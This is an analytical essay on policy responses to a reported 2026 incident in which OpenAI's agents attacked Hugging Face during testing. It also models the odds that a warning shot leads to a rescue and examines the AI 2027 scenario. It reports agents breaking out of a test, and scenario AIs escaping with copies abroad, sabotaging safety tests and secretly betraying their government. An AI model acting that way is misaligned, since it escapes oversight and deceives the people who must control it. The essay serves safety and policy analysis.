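OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By the next day Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had called for mandatory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). On July 23 a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Six House members from both parties also proposed mandatory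 security audits.

Several proposals predated the attack, as Kingdon would expect. Senator Mark Warner had already suggested that companies submit their strongest models to the National Security Agency before release. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a bill Moran had introduced on June 25 to make incident reports compulsory. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a House draft from June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

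The White House finished its own framework for testing AI models around the end of July, after Trump ordered the work in early June. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* explains that the framework is voluntary and that the White House decided not to publish it, so only a few companies have seen the rules.

Twenty-nine House members wrote to OpenAI on August 10 with 23 questions and a request to publish the agents' logs, asking for answers by August 24 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on August 31 without the logs. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Casar called the answer insufficient and set a new deadline. He also said Anthropic hadn't answered his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted boundaries in the past year. Casar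 and his co-signatories could do little about this because their party was in the minority and couldn't issue subpoenas.

*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley opened the investigation on September 10, sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after staff detected the behaviour. There is some reason to doubt that such letters lead to action. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years, including on safeguards, but Congress has done little about it, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

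The European Commission had stronger tools. Its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced models began on August 2, a date lawmakers had set long before the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission can fine companies that ignore such a request or give misleading answers, so they can't treat it like a letter from Casar. By December 6 it was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January and eventually fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

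California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision from 1872. If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

The table counts the days from OpenAI's announcement. When the committee votes in *AI 2027*, the AIs are doing roughly a year's worth of research every week, so the last column divides the days by seven to give years of research at that pace.

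| Day | What happened | Legal force | Years of research at the *AI 2027* pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The White House says it is monitoring the situation | None | 0.3 |
| 2 | House members introduce the Kill Switch Act and propose an audit bill | Proposals | 0.3 |
| About 10 | The White House finishes its testing framework | Voluntary | 1.4 |
| 12 | The EU's enforcement powers begin | Binding | 1.7 |
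| 20 | 29 House members write to OpenAI | Inquiry | 3 |
| 41 | OpenAI replies without the logs | None | 6 |
| 51 | Hawley opens his investigation | Inquiry | 7 |
| About 65 | The United States and China agree to set up an AI safety channel | Political agreement | 9 |
| 80 | The Commission describes its formal requests for information | Inquiry, with possible fines | 11 |
| 118 | California sues OpenAI | Binding only if a court rules for the state | 17 |
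| 122 | The US Treasury Secretary describes an understanding with China on military AI | Political agreement | 17 |
| 138 | The Commission is still assessing the companies' replies | No formal investigation yet | 20 |

Every binding rule that applied in early December 2026 was older than the attack. The main ones were the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which had been in force since January. Congress hadn't passed any of the bills. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year. He will be better placed to pass it from January, when Democrats take control of the House and he joins their leadership.

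### Rules that would miss the next attack

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and one of the models had never been on sale. The Act would also cover a company only if it had spent more than $100 million training the system and, in most cases, earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A laboratory could therefore build an extremely dangerous system and stay outside the Act until it had a successful product.

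European law has a similar gap. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the break-ins. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but nobody has tested that interpretation in court.

The White House framework may make the problem worse. It reportedly encourages companies to wait until a model is as close as possible to release before sharing it with the government, and their employees can't use the model after that. Transformer cites AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks this could push companies to run earlier, less safe versions internally.

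Governments wrote these rules mainly for products, but companies keep the most capable AIs in-house for the first months. CNAS estimates that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. It found no federal oversight of what those internal models could do. It suggests extending the June executive order to powerful models that companies use only internally, which wouldn't need an act of Congress.

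Another obstacle is that when an AI does something alarming, even its developers can't say exactly what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to probable causes, such as damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and redesigned the cabin. Without a known cause, legislators can't write a specific rule like one about wiring. They are left with blunter measures such as tests, reports and shutdown orders.

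Officials have had to choose a diagnosis anyway. The Kill Switch Act refers to a "loss-of-control scenario". California's lawyers reject talk of rogue AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court agrees with them, it will presumably order better isolation and monitoring. That would make another Hugging Face attack less likely, but it wouldn't change the models' goals. A shutdown power addresses a more serious danger, but it only helps if somebody notices the problem in time. OpenAI took nine days to notice the attack, and in the 2026 scenario Agent-4 has a copy outside the country before the President gives the order.

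The government also needs people who can judge what a company tells it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal office for this, receives about $10 million a year from Congress, according to CNAS, compared with roughly $88 million for its British counterpart. After the attack, OpenAI invited in independent evaluators, who needed six days to understand one week of the company's records.

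A hasty law could remove existing protections. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding obligations on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping stricter state laws. Lieu also wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Congress was already debating this before July and has not settled it since the attack.

### Washington and Beijing

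Several success narratives depend on the United States and China restraining each other, and in 2026 their presidents met twice within two months. At the White House on September 24, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders did agree to set up an AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

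In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

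The understanding on military AI also builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to more weapons is much easier than agreeing on how fast to build AI.

Agreeing on a channel within about two months of the attack is quick by historical standards. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline the following June. That August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, after negotiating over testing since 1958. This is probably the best precedent for the optimists, since a near miss led two hostile states to accept a binding limit on their arms race within ten months.

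But other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, and both sides already had thousands of warheads, so neither lost much by stopping those tests. Slowing AI would mean giving up something each government believes could decide the contest, and neither could easily check whether the other had slowed down too. It is also unclear how much the July attack had to do with the talks. Before the summit, China was reportedly worried that someone might use Anthropic's Mythos as an offensive weapon, a fear of American power more than of misaligned AI.

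So far the result looks like the aftermath of Chernobyl, when states quickly agreed to tell each other about accidents but took eight years to agree on how to prevent them. A safety channel could still be valuable if it lets one government warn the other about a model both might be running. In the 2026 scenario, DeepCent's stolen copy of Agent-4 does its damage partly because the Chinese developers don't know what they have.

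### How slow would takeoff have to be?

Let T be the time between an AI's first visible misbehaviour and the point at which nobody can stop it. A new law can help only if

d + l + r < T

where d is the time until the public finds out, l is the time Congress takes to pass the law, and r is the time officials need to write the detailed rules. In 2026, d was 70 days, from the first agent's note on May 12 to OpenAI's announcement on July 21. The Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for r. That leaves l, and history gives a wide range for it. At the slow end is the oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* on March 24, 1989. President Bush signed a law on liability for spills 17 months later, although Congress had been arguing about the subject since the 1970s.

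| Pace of government | Time to pass a law | Total time from first misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Existing powers, used within a week | None needed | 77 days |
| As fast as the 1962 drug law | 87 days | 247 days, or about 8 months |
| Congress passes the Kill Switch Act on December 6, 2026 | 138 days | 298 days, or nearly 10 months |
| As slow as the law after *Exxon Valdez* | 512 days | 672 days, or about 22 months |

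At lawmakers' 2026 pace, a new law could come in time only if takeoff left at least ten months between the first bad sign and the loss of control, and two years would be a safer assumption. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the law covers the right kind of incident, that no court delays it, and that officials use their new power as soon as they have it.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-4 in September and has lost its lead by December. Only the response in the first row of the table fits into that period, and only barely. The US government acts through its existing contract with OpenBrain, and later through the Defense Production Act of 1950. Kokotajlo and colleagues were right not to have Congress pass a new law. With existing powers, 70 of the 77 days passed before the public found out, so better monitoring and a duty to report would save more time than faster political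 decisions could.

In a takeoff of a few weeks, governments would act too late even with the powers they already have, unless somebody caught the AI almost immediately. If takeoff lasts several years, Congress could pass a bad law, learn from the next incident and still have time to correct the law.

### When governments act within days

Governments responded slowly to the Hugging Face attack, but the US government acted quickly in another AI case in 2026. After Trump returned to office, his administration had cancelled a 2023 order that made companies share safety information with the government. In April 2026, Anthropic presented Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In early June, Trump issued the executive order that led to the voluntary testing framework. Later that week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public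 version of Mythos, the government imposed export controls on both models. Kahn and Forlini reported that Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards.

An American government that had promised to leave the industry alone took a leading company's best models out of use within days, without a new law and before any disaster. This is close to what the scenarios require. Around the same time, OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

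Governments have acted as quickly in other kinds of emergencies when an official already had the authority. On September 11, 2001, within about an hour of the first impact, the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Legislatures can also act quickly when the damage is obvious and the remedy is money. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue for the financial system. The stock market plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days after the first vote, 18 days after Lehman failed.

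Regulators with the authority to act on a warning may still respond too weakly. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA could have grounded the aircraft. It believed that trained pilots could cope with the fault, so it reminded them how to handle it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did so on March 13, after most other countries.

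Early steps can also make later ones faster. In 1960, Frances Kelsey at the FDA could keep thalidomide off the American market because of a 1938 law, which Congress had passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. Something similar may be happening with AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that Mythos had alarmed American policymakers a few months earlier. By December the AI Office had used its new powers for the first time, the House had several draft bills, and companies were letting outside evaluators in. Governments would be better prepared for a second serious attack than they were for the first.

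Passing a weak law early can also make it harder to pass a stronger one. Politicians can then say that they have dealt with the problem, and Kingdon found that interest often fades once people believe this, whether or not the law works. The 24-year gap between the two drug laws was also tolerable because medicines did not become thousands of times more powerful between 1938 and 1962, as AI systems could over a similar period.

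The June export controls were easier to impose than an order to stop Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would be. Amazon had found a specific flaw, Anthropic could fix it, and the two weeks of lost sales hurt one company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already stopped the agents itself, which may be why the White House only monitored the situation. In the scenario, the company wants to keep running its best model, the evidence is two odd test results, and officials believe China is two months behind. No government had faced a decision like that by December 2026.

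## How likely is it that all five steps succeed?

A rescue needs all five steps to succeed in sequence, and each has failed in the past. Nobody has measured how often any of them succeeds, so the probabilities in these calculations are only illustrative.

If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that one event leads to a rescue is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For a 50% chance of rescue, each step would need to succeed about 87% of the time.

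In practice, some steps are less likely to succeed than others, and the least likely ones matter most. Suppose misbehaviour is almost sure to show (95%) and the right people usually hear about it (80%). Only half of these warnings convince them, someone with power acts on half of those, and the action is sufficient and in time in 30% of cases. The chance that all five steps succeed is then about 6%. Making the first step certain barely changes that, while raising the last step to 60% doubles it. The incidents of 2026 made visible misbehaviour look much more likely, but this doesn't help the optimistic scenarios much if the later steps are unlikely to succeed.

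### More than one chance

The optimists don't need any particular warning to work, since there may be several. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of success, a single warning fails 83% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 42% with three independent warnings and 60% with five.

But warnings are rarely independent. The response to one can make a response to the next more likely, as when the FDA used a law from 1938 to keep thalidomide off the market. Suppose the last three steps (believing, acting, and acting sufficiently and in time) each rise to 80% for the second warning and 90% for the third, because officials are alert and have a law drafted. The first two steps stay at 70%, because a draft law doesn't make an AI worse at hiding. The chance of at least one rescue from the three warnings then rises to 60%, about the same as from five independent warnings.

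Earlier warnings can also weaken the response to later ones, as people get used to them and officials decide that they have already dealt with the problem. If the chance of success at each of the last three steps falls to 60% for the second warning and 50% for the third, the chance of at least one rescue from the three warnings is only 30%, slightly less than from two independent warnings.

| How the warnings affect each other | First leads to rescue | Second leads to rescue, if the first didn't | Third leads to rescue, if neither did | At least one rescue |
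|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 17% | 17% | 42% |
| Building up | 17% | 25% | 36% | 60% |
| Dulling | 17% | 11% | 6% | 30% |

Even if nobody gets tired of warnings, one failed warning is evidence that the next will fail too. If a company ignored the first warning because a rival was two months behind, it will probably ignore the second for the same reason. In the extreme case, an obstacle that blocks one warning blocks them all, so three warnings give the same 17% chance of a rescue as one.

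After the summer of 2026, some steps seemed to become easier and others harder. Congress had draft bills and the European Commission had begun using its new powers, so acting on a warning had become easier. But OpenAI's dismissals may have made insiders less willing to talk to outsiders, and newer models may be harder to monitor. Each warning also leaves less time than the one before, which makes the fifth step harder. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so halving the chance of one cancels out doubling the chance of another.

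The calculation also assumes that a failed warning does no harm, but Rob Bensinger thought a disaster was four times as likely to make the situation much worse as to make it much better.

### Do five steps make a rescue look too unlikely?

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination the following summer.

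Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a probability that sounds moderate but is too low, and multiplies them until the outcome looks almost impossible.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky, who argues mainly that each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier stages having succeeded. Silver was probably imagining the Trump of 2015 trying to win delegates in the spring of 2016. He should have imagined a Trump who had already been winning for months, and asked what he would then believe about Trump and the voters. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rarely adjust far enough when the success is only hypothetical.

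People are also reluctant to give high probabilities, partly because they have read about overconfidence. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, this must have meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A forecaster who never gave any stage a probability as high as 90% could make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

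The objection applies to the five steps. Someone who believes an AI might kill them is surely more likely to act than someone who doesn't, so 70% may be too low for the fourth step. Using 90% instead raises the chance of a rescue from 17% to 22% for one event, and from 42% to 52% for three independent events. But several heads of AI companies are still racing even though they say they believe in the danger, so 90% may be too high.

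Conditional probabilities can also be lower than they first look. Evidence strong enough to convince everybody will probably come from a very capable AI, late in the takeoff. If so, the warnings most likely to succeed at the third step will tend to be the least likely to succeed at the fifth. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, for example, the President orders Agent-4 shut down after its copy has escaped.

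Another mistake is to treat an optional step as necessary. The third step may be optional. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic's models switched off because it feared their hacking abilities, and nobody had to believe that the models were misaligned.

A good outcome is also possible without a rescue. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment turns out to be easy, and a 42% chance of a rescue if it doesn't. The chance of a good outcome is then about 60%, much higher than the 17% for a single event.

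### Why a detailed story seems likely

The opposite error is to judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. An event is always at least as likely as that event combined with another, because every time both happen, the first one happens. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy.

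In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Linda sounds like a feminist, so adding that detail made the description fit her better. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version of the question, but 36% of them still made the mistake.

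A second experiment is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more than three times as likely.

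In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky suggests counting the details that futurists add to their predictions, because each one can make a prediction sound more plausible while making it less probable. But learning to distrust detailed stories can lead people into the opposite error of being too easily convinced by a critic who splits an outcome into ten stages and multiplies their probabilities.

### What a single scenario can show

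Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to judge how likely it is. A plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps makes a good story, but even a careful plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

The five steps are a good example. With seven in ten at each step, an event can end in six ways:

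| How the event ends | Chance |
|---|---|
| The danger doesn't show itself | 30% |
| It shows itself, but the right people don't learn of it | 21% |
| They learn of it but don't believe it | 15% |
| They believe it, but nobody with power acts | 10% |
| Someone acts, but too weakly or too late | 7% |
| Rescue | 17% |

Each step is more likely to succeed than to fail, but all five succeed only about one time in six. A novelist who chose the most probable outcome at each step would therefore write a rescue, even though the rescue as a whole is unlikely.

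Kokotajlo and colleagues used roughly this method to write the first ending of *AI 2027*, which is a disaster, so the same caution applies to pessimistic stories. They wrote the slowdown ending with a hopeful outcome already in mind, so it is still weaker evidence of how likely such an outcome is. The writers needed one vote to go each way, so the two 6–4 votes don't mean that the chances are even.

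A scenario can rebut the claim that things can't go well. *AI 2027* describes a route from a leaked memo to an aligned AI, and a critic who thinks the route is impossible has to say which step fails. The rebuttal works only if every step is possible. A scenario can include an impossible step, such as an alignment method that wouldn't work, without anyone noticing, because the writers don't know how to solve the alignment problem either.

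The low probability of the exact plot is not a good objection. If ten developments each have an 80% chance given the ones before, all ten happen only 11% of the time. But a rescue doesn't require a leak to the *New York Times* in October 2027. A memo could reach a senator instead, or an outside evaluator could notice the sabotage. Estimating the chance of a rescue would mean weighing all the scenarios that end in one against all those that don't, and a single scenario covers only one of them.

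We learn more from a story by changing its assumptions. When the AI Futures Project moved the rivals closer and let Agent-4 fight back, the same leak no longer saved anyone. This shows which assumptions the rescue depends on, but not how likely the rescue is.

### What forecasters expected to change their minds

The third step, belief, is the only one for which researchers have asked people directly how a warning would affect them. In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4 and three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Philip Tetlock worked on the study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. Staff at Open Philanthropy,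 which paid for the study, had recommended many of the concerned participants.

For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

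The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on a few. The table gives each group's median forecast of how likely each event was and of the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
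|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 10 minutes | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| Two AI disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage | 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 9% | 37% |
| The same two disasters | 1 hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

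The 0.25% figure was the sceptics' quick answer about a single disaster, though it is sometimes reported as their response to a series. After an hour's thought, they expected two disasters of increasing severity to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, slightly more than an evaluator's finding would. By Bayes' rule, they treated the disasters as about 13 times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not. That is a large update, but their starting estimate was so low that they would still have thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

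The sceptics might still have supported caution. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The third step may therefore require less agreement than it seems.

After ten minutes, the concerned group thought two disasters would make a catastrophe more likely, but after an hour they thought the disasters would make it less likely. Perhaps they had thought more about how governments would respond. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so even people who took the danger seriously disagreed about whether a terrible warning would raise or lower the risk.

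Participants gave a lot of weight to the views of people like themselves. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of extinction risk to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put it at 5% or more, but wouldn't change it if leading alignment researchers halved theirs. The same change among alignment researchers would have cut the concerned group's estimate to 6%. A warning may therefore persuade people mostly through the experts they already trust, so an alarmed alignment researcher may have less effect on a sceptic than an alarmed superforecaster.

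The sceptics also said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many would have to go right for it to survive. The five steps reflect the concerned group's view, because they treat disaster as what happens if a step fails. A sceptic would instead list the steps towards extinction and multiply their probabilities, with the same risk of making the result look too unlikely.

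With only 22 participants, these numbers are rough, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well people make conditional forecasts like these. There is some evidence that they do it badly. The concerned participants mostly expected particular policies to hardly change their estimates, but during the project three of them lowered their estimates because the public and politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously. They reacted more strongly to a real change than they had predicted for hypothetical ones, and the sceptics may also have underestimated how much a real disaster would change their estimates.

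## Do the scenarios assume the coordination they say they can do without?

A scenario depends on exceptional coordination if its actors accept losses that such actors rarely accept under similar pressure. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the easiest to check for this, because Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the decisions one at a time.

### The American decisions

The Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down, consists of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. The officials have no stake in the company's profits, which makes a majority against its commercial interest less surprising. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say who voted which way, but if officials held five of the ten seats and all voted to slow down, only one company leader would have had to join them. The first step is also small, since OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory but keeps the model running.

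When a real board overrode its company's commercial interest, its decision was reversed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to a nonprofit mission, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. OpenBrain's committee has the government behind it, which should make its decision harder to reverse. But OpenBrain eventually loses its whole lead and its best model because of the decision, while the voluntary delays of 2026 lasted weeks and no company lost its best model. The committee's vote is unusual, though it doesn't require any rival to cooperate.

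OpenBrain then vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and lets them into its most secret project. Institutions open up quickly after a disaster. President Reagan appointed an outside commission six days after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, and OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records after the Hugging Face attack. OpenBrain goes further by having outsiders help design its next model rather than just study an accident, and many of the best candidates would presumably be working for competitors. Still, OpenBrain gives up only some secrecy, so this is a common kind of response on an unusually large scale.

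The hardest decision to believe comes next, when the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of five American competitors and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. His motives are ordinary, since he gains power and a better chance against China, and presidents use the Act often, as Trump did in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. But the Act mainly lets the government put its own orders first and allocate scarce supplies. Its powers to seize property lapsed in 1953, so closing five companies' main projects would go far beyond its usual use. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the plan is legally and politically possible only because the five chief executives cooperate.

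In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' lawyers were at a judge's house that night, and within two months the Supreme Court had ruled the seizure unlawful. Other companies have accepted government control quietly, as the railways did in December 1917, after the United States entered the First World War. In October 2008, the heads of nine large banks agreed in an afternoon to let the Treasury buy shares in their companies. But the government guaranteed the railways roughly their earlier income and paid the banks $125 billion, whereas OpenBrain's rivals in the scenario accept token payments.

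The chief executives get to join the merged project, and they may prefer a seat in the likely winner to control of a likely loser. They also distrust OpenBrain's safety record and presumably want to monitor it. Their shareholders get no seat, however, and could sue even if the executives didn't. The timing is also odd, because OpenBrain has just gone back to a weaker model, which is when a competitor would normally see its best chance. Five rivals giving up their main business together, for almost no money and without a court fight, is exceptional coordination.

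Kokotajlo and colleagues also need the people who now control the most powerful AI to behave well. The committee makes all conversations with the AI visible to every member, so that nobody can use it to plot against the others. In the 2028 election it gives both major parties the same access to the AI's campaign advice, although the President sits on the committee and his Vice President is running. It does so because some members are idealists and others fear that somebody would tell the press. This may be believable for one election, but in an appendix Kokotajlo and colleagues call it equally plausible that the committee eventually keeps its power for good. They acknowledge that their story relies on exceptional people, describing the ending as muddling through by "luck, rude awakenings, pivots, intense technical alignment effort, and virtuous people winning power struggles".

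### No deal with China, until the AIs make one

Kokotajlo and colleagues are much less optimistic about China. By December 2027 China is level with America, but it expects to fall too far behind to catch up because America has more computing power, and it is considering war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Both governments have been working on ways to verify a deal, but they do nothing because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technology to catch the other cheating, whatever its engineers think.

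In June 2028 American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, the new Chinese model, is probably misaligned and offer tests that China could run in its own datacentres. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans suspect it sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress.

The AIs negotiate the treaty a month later. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4, the American model, gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The two governments sign a decoy treaty that requires them to replace their chips with ones that run only a jointly designed AI, built to enforce the terms. Once most of the chips on both sides have been replaced, the AI running on a government's own chips would resist any attempt to cheat.

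No human government does anything out of character here. But this kind of treaty needs an AI that reliably does what its designers intend, so it can't help during the period before anyone knows how to build one. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain gets through that period without a deal with China because, after the merger, it has five times China's computing power. The scenario avoids needing a deal with Beijing at that stage by assuming an implausible one among American companies.

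### What Karnofsky leaves out

Holden Karnofsky's two earlier success stories assume coordination, since he says they rely on a leading company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices. Companies in a race rarely volunteer to merge with competitors or let a monitor shut down their projects.

In "Success without dignity", Karnofsky imagines a world that handles the problem badly, and he keeps strictly to that assumption. In the first stage, before anyone has trustworthy AI of roughly human ability, interpretability research might prove that AI systems are dangerous and so lead to a regime of standards and monitoring. Karnofsky mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside, because such a regime would be a lot more "dignified" than the worlds he has in mind.

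Karnofsky's minimal story therefore does without this rescue. In it, humanity avoids disaster because early AIs turn out to lack ambitious aims of their own, or because simple measures, such as having AIs check each other's work, happen to be good enough. He compares this to a bednet with gaping holes, which may still keep somebody from catching malaria. The story does include a demonstration of danger, but only in the second stage, when somebody already has safe AIs.

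This is consistent, but the outcome depends on how the technology happens to turn out. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky put the chance of things going well at about 50% even if people remain reckless, and rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. A reader who thinks alignment is hard will put the chance much lower. To get a good ending, that reader has to add back the proof of danger and the monitoring regime that Karnofsky considered too dignified.

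### Cooperation after a shared fright

Optimists can reply that the regime wouldn't be exceptional, because frightened people often cooperate. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American electricity companies set up an institute to inspect each other's nuclear plants, since another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. In July 1974 eleven scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. Although no accident had happened, researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February.

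*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about states. It assigns each of two countries a payoff of 5 if neither races. If only one races, that country gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each would therefore rather cooperate if it expects the other to. The paper concludes that once the leading nations understand the risks, cooperation is "far from unrealistic".

The electricity companies mostly served separate regions, though, and the scientists lost only some months of work. None of them risked letting a competitor win everything. A small game shows what a shared fright can do when someone does run that risk. Two companies, A and B, each choose to race or pause, and the first number in each pair is A's payoff:

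| | Before the warning | If both believe that any racing costs each of them 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B pauses | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| A pauses, B races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Before the warning, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. Afterwards, if B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by racing, so a mutual pause is stable. But if B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by pausing, so mutual racing is also stable, and the warning alone doesn't ensure cooperation.

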